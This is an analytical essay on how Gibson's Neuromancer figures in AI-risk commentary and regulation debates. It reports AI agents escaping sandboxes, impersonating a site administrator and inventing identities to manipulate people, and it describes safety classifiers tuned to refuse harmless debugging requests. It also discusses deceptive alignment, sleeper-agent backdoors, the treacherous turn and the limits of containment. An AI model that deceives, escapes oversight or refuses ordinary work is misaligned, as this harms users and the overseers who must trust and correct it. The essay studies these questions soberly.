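# Neuromancer in Later Commentary on AI Risk

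## What the novel says about its AIs and the Turing Police

*Neuromancer* (1984) is William Gibson's first novel. It won the Hugo, Nebula and Philip K. Dick awards, popularized the word "cyberspace", and helped to found cyberpunk, a branch of science fiction that sets advanced technology among criminals and decaying cities. The plot follows a hacker and a hired fighter who break into the home of a very rich family to carry out a robbery. They gradually learn that they are working for an artificial intelligence, Wintermute, which wants them to remove the limits on its mind. An international agency, the Turing Police, exists to prevent the removal of such limits. Wintermute also wants to merge with a second AI, Neuromancer, which gives the book its title and does not want the merger.

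Writers on AI have since read the book as a forecast in which Wintermute represents self-improving AI and the Turing Police represent AI regulation. How well each reading fits depends on details of the plot, starting with who owns the AIs.

### Who owns the AIs

Both AIs belong to Tessier-Ashpool S.A., which is both a corporation and a family. None of its shares have traded on the open market for more than a hundred years. Family members clone themselves and take turns in frozen sleep. They live in Villa Straylight, a sealed maze at the tip of Freeside, an orbiting resort they own almost entirely. Wintermute's mainframe is in Berne and the AI Neuromancer's is in Rio, and the two seem to connect through the villa.

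Gibson describes Wintermute's legal position in a conversation among thieves. The Finn, who deals in stolen software, looks Wintermute up and finds that it has "limited Swiss citizenship", while the company owns the mainframe and the original software. Gibson never explains what the citizenship allows. The AIs seem able to earn something, since another character mentions that they can work hard and buy themselves time "to write cookbooks or whatever". The same character compares the arrangement to owning a man's brain and everything he knows while his thoughts hold Swiss papers, and he wishes the AI luck. Taciuch writes in *Neuromancer Discussion Questions & Issues*, a set of university teaching notes, that Wintermute owns its thoughts but not its body. This may overstate what Wintermute owns, since the company holds the software as well as the hardware, and it is hard to see which thoughts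 are left for Wintermute.

### What holds them back

Most of what readers learn about the limits on AIs comes from Dixie Flatline, a recording of a dead hacker's skills and personality on a read-only cassette. He describes three limits. The AIs have "hard-wired shackles" that keep them from getting any smarter. Every AI ever built also has "an electro-magnetic shotgun wired to its forehead", presumably a device that wipes the machine with a pulse, though nobody in the book explains it. The third limit is the Turing Police, who work for the Turing Registry, which keeps the AIs' registration numbers. The Flatline says Turing will wipe an AI the nanosecond it starts figuring out ways to make itself smarter.

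In AI safety terms, these are all forms of containment, meaning measures that limit what an AI system can reach or become, whatever its goals. Case, the hacker at the centre of the story, says that the really clever AIs are as smart as the Turing Police will let them get. The crime is trying to exceed that limit, whether or not anyone is harmed. The rule doesn't concern consciousness either, at least as the characters describe it, although LitCharts' study guide *Turing Police Quotes in Neuromancer* says the agency's job is to make sure that AIs "don't grow too powerful or self-aware".

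The agency's name can mislead in a similar way. It recalls the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, which a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its conversation from a person's. Friesen (2007), in *The Creation and Dissolution of Binaries in William Gibson’s Neuromancer*, calls the name an ironic homage. Both AIs are experts at impersonating people, as Friesen observes, but nobody in the book tries to arrest them for it.

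The Turing Police do try to prevent what is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI, which then does the same. The idea is older than the novel. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, set it out in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could improve on itself in turn, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep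 it under control. The rule that the Flatline describes would stop Good's intelligence explosion at its first step.

### Wintermute's plan

The earliest step that Gibson mentions comes about twenty years before the main action, when Wintermute can use only the villa's security and custodial systems. Through them it sees somebody lose a key it will need. It gets an eight-year-old boy to leave the key in a particular drawer, then kills him so that nobody else will find the key. All the official limits on Wintermute are in force at the time, but they restrict how intelligent it may become and do very little about how it uses the intelligence it already has.

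Wintermute also needs a human to act for it, and it finds Willis Corto. Corto, a colonel, survived a disastrous raid on Russia and then gave largely invented testimony that saved the careers of officers responsible for it. He killed the aide who had arranged this, drifted through crime, and ended up catatonic in a French institution, where an experimental programme gave schizophrenic patients small computers to play with. Wintermute reached Corto through his computer and built a new personality, Armitage, on top of what remained of him. Corto was recorded as the experiment's only success. Armitage has no detectable private life, and he sits staring at the wall until he has something to do.

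Armitage hires Molly, a fighter with blades under her fingernails, and then Case, who can no longer connect to cyberspace because his former employers damaged his nervous system after he stole from them. A clinic in Chiba, Japan, repairs him by a process so advanced that the clinic's owner later applies for seven basic patents. Armitage keeps control of Case through small sacs of toxin dissolving in his blood vessels, which will cripple him again unless he finishes the job and Armitage supplies the remedy.

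The first job is to steal the Flatline, a recording of one of Case's teachers, who got his name by surviving brain death after trying to break into the AI in Rio. Sense/Net, a media company, keeps the cassette in its library. To cover the theft, a gang called the Panther Moderns stages a terrorist hoax in the building, causing a panic that a Turing agent later says killed fourteen people. Wintermute likes working with the Flatline because the recording always does what Wintermute expects. Living people are harder to predict. Wintermute's projections gave Molly little chance of wandering in on the suicide of old Ashpool, the head of the family, but she does. Wintermute says it is better at improvising than at planning.

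In Istanbul the crew picks up Peter Riviera, a sadist who can project illusions. His task is to charm Lady 3Jane, a daughter of the family, into letting Molly inside the villa. Case then receives a package containing a Chinese military virus that can break through an AI's defences. He traces the supplier, a Frankfurt firm, to an owner in Berne and then through several more owners to Tessier-Ashpool, which means the family's own companies have supplied the weapon for an attack on the family. The Flatline says he cannot see how anyone would tell a move by the parent company from one the AI makes on its own.

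### The arrest

The Turing Police have been following all this. They noticed the seven patents, and one agent, Michèle, suggests that repairing Case may have been Wintermute's first mistake. They lost Case's trail, found it again as he left for Istanbul, and had Sense/Net run an inventory, which showed that the Flatline was missing. Three agents, whom Case has mistaken for rich French teenagers on holiday, wait in his hotel room in Freeside and charge him with "conspiracy to augment an artificial intelligence".

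Case asks the Turing agents whether they have jurisdiction in Freeside. They answer that their treaties allow them great flexibility, and that they create more when they need it. Michèle, one of the agents, tells him that he has no care for his species, and that people have dreamed for thousands of years of pacts with demons, which are only now possible. The agents say they will shoot him on the spot unless he comes to Geneva to testify at Wintermute's trial.

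A trial is hard to reconcile with the Flatline's account, in which Turing wipes an offending AI in a nanosecond. The agents know Wintermute by name and have reconstructed much of what it has done, yet they still want a witness, and the electromagnetic shotgun is never fired. Wintermute's limited citizenship may entitle it to a hearing, but Gibson doesn't say.

The agents do not get Case off Freeside. As they walk him across a bridge, Wintermute flies a small pleasure aircraft into them. Its propeller kills one agent, and the wreck sweeps Michèle into the canyon below. A gardening robot drops out of a tree onto the third. Wintermute says afterwards that it had to do it, and that the agents would have killed Case without hesitation. Judging by the scene in the hotel room, that is probably right. The Flatline warns that there are many more agents, but no second team arrives in time.

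### The password and the merger

Armitage's personality is by now breaking down. Corto resurfaces, believes he is back in his war, and tries to escape in a lifeboat. Wintermute lets him launch with the hatch open.

Wintermute cannot overcome the last restraint by intelligence alone. Someone must speak a password to a jewelled head, a talking computer terminal in the innermost room of the villa, at the moment when the virus breaks through. Wintermute does not know the password and could not know it even if Case found it out and told it. It describes itself as "that which knoweth not the word". After manipulating people and machines for decades, it depends at the last step on a human being who is free to refuse. 3Jane knows the word, and for a while she refuses to say it, on the reasonable ground that the Turing Police would come after her.

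The AI Neuromancer also resists. It stops Case's brain activity and places him on a simulated beach, where he can stay for good with Linda Lee, a girlfriend who died in Chiba. Friesen contrasts Wintermute, which forces people and plays on their hatreds, with the AI Neuromancer, which tries charm and leaves Case the choice. *Something Bigger*, an undated student essay, asks why the AI Neuromancer does not kill the crew, as Wintermute killed the agents, and suggests that it lacks the drive. Case walks away from the beach. He and Molly bring 3Jane to the head, she says the word while Case steers the virus, and the two AIs become one. At this stage, the gain in power comes from joining two existing minds rather than from anyone designing a better one.

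The merged mind keeps its bargains, so Case gets rid of the toxin and the crew get their money. It also alters the Turing records, removing the evidence of the crime and leaving the agency with nothing to act on. Some time later it appears to Case and tells him that it now extends through the whole matrix, the worldwide computer network. He asks if it is running the world, and it replies, in effect, that nothing is different. It has found a sign of another mind like itself in old recordings of transmissions from the Centauri system, and this seems to be what interests it. It makes no demands, and the novel doesn't show it seizing anything more. Critics have interpreted this short scene in different ways. Lance Olsen, one of the critics Friesen surveys, finds as much of Frankenstein's monster in the merged mind as of universal harmony. Friesen adds drily that it is always safe to call the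 AIs beyond human understanding.

### Why Wintermute wants to merge

Wintermute cannot explain its own goal. It compares itself to a salmon swimming upstream. It feels a compulsion and has thought about it at enormous length, but does not know the reason for it. The book's best explanation is that somebody built the compulsion in. 3Jane's mother, Marie-France Tessier, commissioned both AIs. She wanted the family to live in symbiosis with them, with the machines making the corporate decisions and the people becoming parts of one immortal entity, something like a hive. Her husband, Ashpool, could not accept this and strangled her. 3Jane suspects that both AIs grew out of capacities her mother had ordered built into the original software, and Case concludes near the end that Marie-France must have given Wintermute its drive to unite with the other AI. Both are inferring this, as the novel never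 shows the original design and 3Jane describes her mother as extremely secretive.

*Something Bigger* goes further and argues that Marie-France split the AI in two to get around the Turing rules. Wintermute has the motive to grow but cannot know what the motive is for, so it is not technically trying to make itself smarter. The AI Neuromancer has the capacity to grow but no wish to use it, so neither half breaks the rules alone. This reading fits the plot closely, though Gibson may not have planned so close a fit, and it would explain why the police go after the human accomplices.

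Marie-France's part in the story also makes it hard to say whether Wintermute is aligned, which in AI research means that a system pursues what its makers or users intend. Wintermute works against its living owners and deceives nearly everyone it deals with, but as far as anyone can tell, it does what Marie-France wanted when she commissioned it.

### What Gibson knew and meant

Gibson had no technical theory of the AIs or their policing. He did not understand computers or networks in much detail when he wrote the book, and mainly wanted their vocabulary. In 2004 he said the novel had lasted because of his "almost perfect ignorance" of the technology. He thought the parts he had made up entirely still looked bright, but those based on the little he knew had dated, such as a rattling mechanical printer and a hacker urgently demanding a modem. He sympathised with the thirteen-year-old who gets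 twenty pages in and wants to know why Chiba City has no mobile phones.

Gibson has said that he wrote the novel and its two sequels to reflect the 1980s, and he did not present the book as prophecy. He pictured the action in the 2030s but deliberately kept dates out of the text. He also worked without a firm outline, in what he called "blind animal panic" at the thought of losing the reader's attention, and did not know how the story would end when he began. So it is risky to treat the merged mind's indifference to human affairs as his considered opinion of what such a machine would do.

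## Wintermute as a picture of self-improving AI

Professional AI risk researchers seldom mention Wintermute. No named safety researcher who builds an argument on the novel turned up in searches pairing it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI since the early 2000s, or with LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's early discussion took place. Any of the standard books may still mention the novel in passing, because the searches did not cover the full text of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) or Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

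When safety researchers trace their worries to fiction, they tend to name works other than *Neuromancer*. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a classification of the harms AI could do to whole societies, credit Samuel Butler, writing in 1863, and the playwright Karel Čapek, writing in 1920, with recognising the danger first. They cite Good for runaway self-improvement. Musa Giuliano (2020) reports in *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* that Yudkowsky named Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* as the starting point for one of his proposals for aligning a superintelligence. The field seems to have found other novels more useful than *Neuromancer*.

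The comparison with Wintermute comes mostly from bloggers and essayists, most of whom make it briefly. Vaca (2024), in *VURT YOUR ENTHUSIASM (22)*, gives the common reading in one line, that an AI wants to break free of its restraining programming. The blog post *ahead of curve* (2023) prints the Flatline's speech about shackles beside that year's public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and leaves readers to draw the conclusion. Pootlepress' *What William Gibson got right (and wrong) about AI in Neuromancer*, a company blog post, says Gibson was right about conscious AIs with goals and about an AI that acts through people. HackerNoon's *who the ai works for* is more sceptical of the image of Wintermute as a rebel, and reads it as wanting only more freedom within the existing order.

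### Price's two kinds of AI

In June 2025, Phil Price wrote a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog about what *Neuromancer* teaches about the role of AI in society, and he returned to the subject a year later in *Golems, auditors, and AI*. Price (2026) describes two kinds of artificial intelligence in the novel. People could pretty much build the first today with a large language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots. The second is an artificial general intelligence, which has imagination and desires as well as computing power. Price also asks whether a language model can have desires or can only pretend to have them, a question that the quick comparisons skip. He thinks the answer is open, as is whether the distinction makes sense.

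Price approaches the problem through two comic fantasy novels by Terry Pratchett. In *Feet of Clay*, people use golems as they would use industrial robots, and nobody feels bad about it because golems supposedly have no emotions. Then some golems make a golem of their own and try to give it something more human. Price takes their wish to do this as a sign that they were never emotionless. In *Thief of Time*, nearly emotionless beings called auditors make themselves human bodies in order to study people. The bodies get hungry and feel pain, and the auditors begin to want things. A language model has no such body. Anyone can tell one to pretend that it wants to take over the world, but Price asks whether it would then really want to, or want anything at all. He admits that this settles little, since he can't see how nerves feel pain any more than he can see how circuits could.

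Price does not say in the summary which character belongs to the first kind. It is presumably the Flatline, who talks like the dead hacker he is a recording of and says he isn't human but responds like one. If so, Gibson already complicated the division by having the Flatline ask Case to erase him when the job is over. Readers can take this request as a real wish or as what the dead man would have said, and Price finds much the same puzzle in language models.

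Whether an AI really wants anything may matter less than it seems for judging how dangerous it is. *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) begins with the worm that Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released in November 1988. This small program copied itself from machine to machine and within a day had infected some 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet, though nobody supposes that it wanted to. An AI agent that only acts out a wish could likewise cause real harm if it has access to the internet. Desire still matters to the comparison in another way, because Wintermute holds to one aim for about twenty years, through every change of plan and personnel, while a role that a model takes on for one conversation may not last like that.

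### A drive that somebody built in

The best-known argument for expecting an AI to make itself smarter applies even if nobody gave it that goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the argument in 2008, using the example of a chess-playing robot. In a passage that Musa Giuliano quotes, he wrote that without special precautions the robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety. These behaviors would follow from its having a goal and being able to plan, even though none of them would be in its original program. The robot can't win games while it is turned off, more computing power lets it search more moves, and spare copies protect it against accidents. The reasoning would be almost the same if the goal were proving theorems or making paperclips.

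Bostrom called the general claim instrumental convergence. An agent pursues final goals for their own sake and instrumental goals because they help with something else. Agents with very different final goals will often have the same instrumental ones. Bostrom's list includes survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. The claim concerns what would be useful to a capable planner. Whether a particular system will pursue these goals depends on how far-reaching its final goals are and how the alternatives compare.

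Wintermute's wish to merge doesn't fit this pattern. Omohundro's robot would want more intelligence for the sake of chess and could say so if asked, but Wintermute cannot say what the merger is for. As far as the characters can tell, Marie-France Tessier gave it the drive to merge, so the merger works as a final goal. Wintermute is therefore a poor example of the argument that most worries safety researchers, that a dangerous wish could arise without anyone putting it there.

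The theory fits Wintermute's behaviour on the way to the merger much better. Wintermute acquires people, equipment and a military virus, kills a child to keep a key hidden, and kills the agents who try to prevent the merger. An AI with some other large and forbidden project might do the same things.

The AI Neuromancer illustrates instrumental convergence even better than Wintermute does, though commentators rarely use it. An anonymous 2026 essay, *neuromancer predicted everything*, credits Gibson with the observation that any sufficiently capable agent that understands its constraints will try to remove them. But the AI Neuromancer is under the same kind of constraints and fights to prevent the merger that would lift them. Instrumental convergence can explain this, because an agent that expects a change to replace its goals has a reason to resist the change, even if it would make the agent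 more powerful. Bostrom's list of instrumental goals includes both becoming more capable and preserving one's current goals, and in the novel the two conflict.

If the drive came from Marie-France, then Wintermute is in one sense obedient, even as it breaks the law and deceives its present owners. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) asks "aligned to what?" and answers that human intentions and values don't supply a single, fixed target. The Tessier-Ashpools could illustrate this, since no version of Wintermute could have been aligned at once with Marie-France, with the husband who killed her over her plan, and with the daughter who at first withholds the password.

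Critch and Russell sort most of their risks by asking what a technology's creators intended and whether the technology serves those intentions well. Wintermute is hard to classify this way, even if Marie-France is treated as its only creator. The drive she built into it brings about the merger, but her plan fails because the merged mind shows no interest in joining with the family. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1964 that learning machines might behave like the magic in fairy tales, which grants people's requests literally, whatever they meant. Wintermute can therefore fairly be called obedient only in the sense that it carries out its instruction.

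Wintermute would not have been safe even if it had been perfectly obedient. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) summarises the philosopher Simon Friederich's argument that AI which reliably does what its operators want could still lead to catastrophe, because it would give near-absolute power to whoever controls it. Marie-France's plan, in which the machines would make the decisions for a very rich family that never dies, comes close to what he fears. People outside the family had little reason to hope that Wintermute would carry it out in full.

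### Getting its way through people

The anonymous essay's strongest claim is that Wintermute's plot amounts to deceptive alignment, a term from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. A deceptively aligned system develops a goal during training that differs from the one its developers are training it towards. It works out that they would change its goal if they noticed, so it behaves as they want until it no longer has to. Wintermute does deceive people, but the novel never shows anyone training it or shows it behaving well to pass a test, and its secret goal is apparently the one its designer chose.

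A second study that the essay cites, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), is closer to the plot than the essay suggests. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained models to behave deceptively when a particular trigger appeared, then found that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Because the researchers planted the hidden behaviour themselves, the study shows that such behaviour can persist but gives little evidence of how often it would arise unprompted. The drive that Marie-France built into Wintermute also outlasts the restraints that other people put on it.

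According to the same essay, Wintermute persuades its team rather than coercing them. This is wrong about Case, who is coerced with sacs of toxin in his blood vessels, and it is an odd way to describe rebuilding Corto's mind. Wintermute does still rely heavily on persuasion. It appears to Case with the faces and voices of people he knows, offers each crew member something they want, and pays them.

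Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates and trades with people while it is weak, because that serves it better, and can take what it wants once nobody can stop it. Its early good behaviour therefore reveals little about its goals, and Bostrom adds that it might conceal its plan until it is strong enough. Wintermute does conceal its plan, and it disposes of Armitage once he breaks down. But after the merger, when the new mind could presumably ignore its debts, Case gets his cure and the crew get their money. This is the reverse of the turn Bostrom describes, though it is weak evidence of good character because the new mind gives up almost nothing by keeping its side of the deal.

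Real AI agents have now used some of Wintermute's methods. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, counts three major incidents in which agents escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and took unauthorised actions, including breaking into websites. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while they worked together on tasks. On 26 May they began making some of their edits from an account they had created, whose name looked identical to a site administrator's but had a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one. In another incident, during a security evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute, agents invented human identities and used them to manipulate people.

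A false account in an administrator's name works in the same way as Wintermute's use of the Finn's face, because people lower their guard with someone they recognise. The motives are much less alike. The agents on the wiki were trying to complete tasks, and nobody has established why they imitated the administrator. For this reason, Moody objects to the word "rogue" as an anthropomorphism that suits headlines and hides the real issues. A reader thinking of Wintermute will tend to assume there is a long plan behind such an incident, when a poorly constrained attempt to finish a job would explain it.

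### One merger and many small steps

Wintermute improves in a single jump, when the two AIs merge, while self-improvement at AI companies has so far consisted of a great deal of ordinary work. AI reportedly wrote 80% of the code behind Anthropic's Claude, a figure that *AI self-improvement tests the limits of human control* (Walsh, 2026) connects with fears of self-improvement.

Even if AI writes most of the code, research does not necessarily go faster. If a share *h* of the work on a new model still needs people and AI does the rest instantly, the whole job can go at most 1/*h* times as fast. The limit is 2 times when *h* is a half, 10 times when it is a tenth, and 100 times when it is a hundredth. (The 80% reported for Claude's code does not make *h* a fifth, because writing code is only part of the work.) Most of the acceleration comes when the last few human tasks disappear, so a long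 period of automation with little speedup could end abruptly. Gibson's sudden jump may therefore be less fanciful than the present record suggests, although this depends on AI eventually taking over those last tasks, which may well be the hardest.

The novel is also misleading about who starts the improvement. Wintermute pursues it secretly, against the law and its owners' wishes, whereas the people in charge of AI companies have chosen to have AI write their code. Current models also don't usually rewrite themselves. They help people write the software and run the experiments that produce the next model. Noosphere89, a LessWrong commenter, suggests in *Noosphere89's Shortform* that early AI systems should be unable to change their own source code, which is roughly the purpose of the novel's hard-wired shackles. But a model could obey that rule and still do most of the work on its successor.

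### Whether a story is evidence

Many safety researchers would object to using a novel this way. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, complains that more than half the time he tries to introduce advanced AI, people reply with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. LessWrong's page *generalization from fictional evidence* defines the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented and selected for a story. Bostrom (2015), in *A Difficult Topic*, finds it bizarre that people feel they must discuss science fiction whenever the future of machine intelligence comes up.

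Fiction can mislead even readers who know it is invented. Each added detail makes a scenario less probable, because more things have to be true at once, but it also makes the scenario easier to picture, so it feels more probable. Readers remember Wintermute together with the password, the jewelled head and the orbiting villa. Plot distorts the picture further, because good stories need conflict and tension, as the physicist John Cramer observed in a comment that Musa Giuliano quotes, and accurate forecasts do not. Gibson was afraid of boring his readers when he wrote the book, and a thriller writer would want a merger that depends on one word spoken at one moment, whatever he believed about machines.

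The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start and has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She adds that fiction has taught the public to imagine thinking machines, and that technologists who speak earnestly about such machines draw on that familiarity. On this view, a reader who sees Wintermute in a chatbot helps to market it. Bender's point about audiences is persuasive. Her claim that AI products are really separate systems, each built for its own purpose, is harder to accept for current models, since the same model can translate, write software and operate as an agent.

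Some writers do what Yudkowsky warns against. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Elon's Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong*, says openly that he will take science fiction as his guide to AI because no earlier invention had the potential to replace humans altogether. That may be a reason to distrust economic history as a guide to AI, but it doesn't show that novelists are better informed.

Yudkowsky's own practice supports a more modest defence of fiction. He cited the novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* when discussing his proposal for aligning a superintelligence. Kaj Sotala, an AI safety researcher, asked whether this was legitimate, given that the book offers an example of an AI whose moral programming fails in conditions its designer had not foreseen. Musa Giuliano thinks there is a strong case for separating an example that somebody picks for a stated reason from one that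 comes to mind because everyone has seen the film. A story used in the first way can show that something is possible, but not that it is likely.

Even the claim that an AI could possibly behave like Wintermute needs some care, because an author can make any plan succeed, as Gibson does when Wintermute's aircraft hits the Turing agents. The novel can still separate ideas that people tend to run together. Wintermute carries out its designer's instruction and is dangerous anyway, and it commits its first murder while every limit on its intelligence is still in place. Anyone who assumed that an obedient AI must be safe, or that a cap on intelligence would be enough, has a reason to look for the missing step in the argument. Incident reports and experiments are needed to find out how often real systems behave like this.

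## The Turing Police as a picture of AI regulation

For most of the novel's life, the Turing Police had no real counterpart. *Ahead of the Curve*, the blog post that set the Flatline's speech beside the 2023 statement on extinction, ends with its author wondering whether real Turing cops will appear within a lifetime. In *Does Australia need its own Turing Police?*, Roberts uses the agency to ask whether Australia and like-minded countries need their own safeguards on military AI.

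Legal writing on new technology has more often turned to Isaac Asimov, whose stories gave robots three built-in laws, beginning with a ban on harming humans. Chesterman (2023), a law professor in Singapore, calls those laws a staple of the literature, though more of a cultural touchstone than a serious proposal. Asimov put the safeguard inside the robot and trusted the engineers to get it right. Gibson's scheme is arguably closer to what regulators do, because his AIs have built-in limits but are also policed by an agency that keeps a register and arrests people.

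Technology journalist Steve Ranger compared the Turing Police with real AI regulation in ITPro's *Why Neuromancer's warnings could shape tomorrow's laws*, a few months before the book turned forty. He credited Gibson with foreseeing that AI and the laws governing it would become a huge issue, but expected real policing to be much harder. A large language model runs on many machines in the cloud, and lightweight versions run on phones and laptops, so there is "no one forehead to threaten". Ranger also doubted that conspiracy to augment an artificial intelligence would ever become a crime. He thought this probably wouldn't matter, because smaller decisions, such as a middle manager using AI to cut costs, would do more to shape AI's effects over the next few years.

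He was calm partly because he expected human-level general AI to be years, and most likely decades, away. Many people thought so around the start of 2024, but the forecast now looks poor. Within three years, the US government was treating a commercial model's ability to break into software as a national security issue.

### June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners working on cyberdefence. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either, including foreign employees working in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

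Five days later the heads of several AI companies had lunch with the G7 leaders at Évian in France. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules for AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports, citing one person with knowledge of the talks, that Amodei wanted cooperation on structured access to the most advanced models and on a chip trade that excludes China.

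In *Turing Police* (2026), the technologist Mark Pesce treats the export controls as the enforcement half of the Turing Registry and the G7 proposals as the regulatory half. Enforcement came before regulation, a reversal he says is common in a crisis.

Neither half has proved very solid. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after eighteen days, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports the conditions from a letter by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce.

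The G7 lunch produced no binding commitments, though G7 Research Group (2026) counts it as the first time heads of AI companies had joined the leaders in a working session. At the lunch, Hassabis asked for "a U.S.-led standards body". Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urges governments to accept the offer on condition that the standards are binding. Its model is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. A country that ignores the task force's standards can end up blacklisted in the financial markets. Quartz (2026) reports that on the day of the lunch China's foreign minister called for a different body, a global AI organization open to all countries. By contrast, Gibson's Turing Registry apparently has no rival, and its agents can make an arrest in orbit.

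The export controls resemble the novel more closely in how far the officials stretched their powers, as the Turing agents do with their flexible treaties. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), finds little precedent for the controls. For years the department had advised companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet, without handing over the code, was not an export, but now it treated access to a model as one. It also relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

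The government, however, acted on a report that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. It did not accuse Anthropic of the offence in the book, letting an AI make itself smarter. The worry was about what people might do with the model, which no Turing agent in the book shows any interest in.

### Three tiers and a merger

Pesce expects regulation to sort models into three tiers. Small models that run on phones would go unregulated, stronger ones would need approval, and the strongest would be available only to a few. Two separate registries would license the models and their users.

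Pesce also argues that the tiers won't stay separate. A model's abilities depend partly on its harness, the software that gives it tools, keeps its notes and lets it try again after a mistake. With a good harness, a model from the unregulated tier might do the work of one from the tier above. Developers can also combine models. His example is OpenRouter's product Fusion, which combined Fable 5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and reportedly scored better than Fable 5 alone. He suspects that governments will eventually discourage or ban such techniques. He also fears that checking every combination could cost businesses more than the AI saves them.

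Pesce quotes only the arrest scene, but the rest of the plot supports him better. Wintermute and the AI Neuromancer are both on the register, and they combine into the mind that escapes the Turing Police. The Fusion example proves less than he needs. One of the models it combined was already among the strongest on sale, so it shows that a top model can get better with help, not that two models regulators consider safe would combine into one they would restrict. Pesce says only that this seems likely.

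He borrows a larger forecast from Steve Yegge, a software engineer and blogger. Yegge thinks that within two or three generations of models, governments will control AI as they control nuclear weapons, allowing only a few organisations to use it, under supervision. He expects the AI supply chain to limit access, as the difficulty of getting enriched uranium does for nuclear weapons. Sobhan reports that on the day the controls ended, John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, also likened the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. But unlike uranium, a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can be copied as easily as any other file by anyone who obtains them.

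### A register of models

The European Union's AI Act is probably the nearest thing in force to a Turing Registry. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes it as the first comprehensive legal framework specifically for AI. The Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes once a model's training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and the Commission must publish a list of these models. Developers must also test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

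The threshold measures how much computing went into training a model, which is only a rough guide to how capable the model is. It also has Pesce's problem, since neither a better harness nor joining two finished models adds to the training total. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but someone has to notice the model first.

One passage in the Act's preamble comes close to Gibson. It lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the risks developers should consider. In the novel, an AI can be wiped for such behavior, while the Act treats it as a risk to assess and manage. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. If AI does begin to improve itself, it will very likely do so at that stage, inside a company.

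### How anyone would know

The Flatline says the Turing Police will act within a nanosecond. To do that, they would need a detector that is never wrong and never late, and there is a mathematical argument that no such detector can exist.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) bases its argument on a theorem of Alan Turing's. Turing proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose there were a perfect harm detector, which could correctly determine, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people. For any program *T*, one could write a longer program that first runs *T* in isolation and then, if *T* stops, does something harmful. The longer program harms people exactly when *T* stops, so the detector would also reveal whether *T* stops.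 Turing proved that nothing can do this for every *T*, so a perfect harm detector cannot exist.

A related result, Rice's theorem, extends this to almost any question about what programs do. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people might not even know when a superintelligent machine had arrived. This conclusion is more damaging for the Turing Police, because their rule is about intelligence, not harm.

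The proof is sound, but it rules out less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that no procedure can give the right answer for every possible program, whereas a regulator only has to judge the particular systems in front of it. Busy beavers, which the paper discusses, are a good example. These are tiny programs that write as many marks as they can on a blank tape before stopping. No general method can identify them, but mathematicians can still settle particular cases. When the paper appeared, the best known program with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and the behaviour of about forty others of the same size was still unknown. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge resolved every remaining case and proved that no program of that size beats the best known one.

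A regulator can also choose which kind of mistake to risk. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if the controls stop it when there is reason to predict harm and otherwise let it act. An inspector who blocks everything doubtful doesn't meet that definition but may still keep people safe. Anthropic does something like this with its classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests to Fable 5. It sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, which leaves a margin when somebody finds a way past them. As a result, some users who want help with ordinary debugging are turned away.

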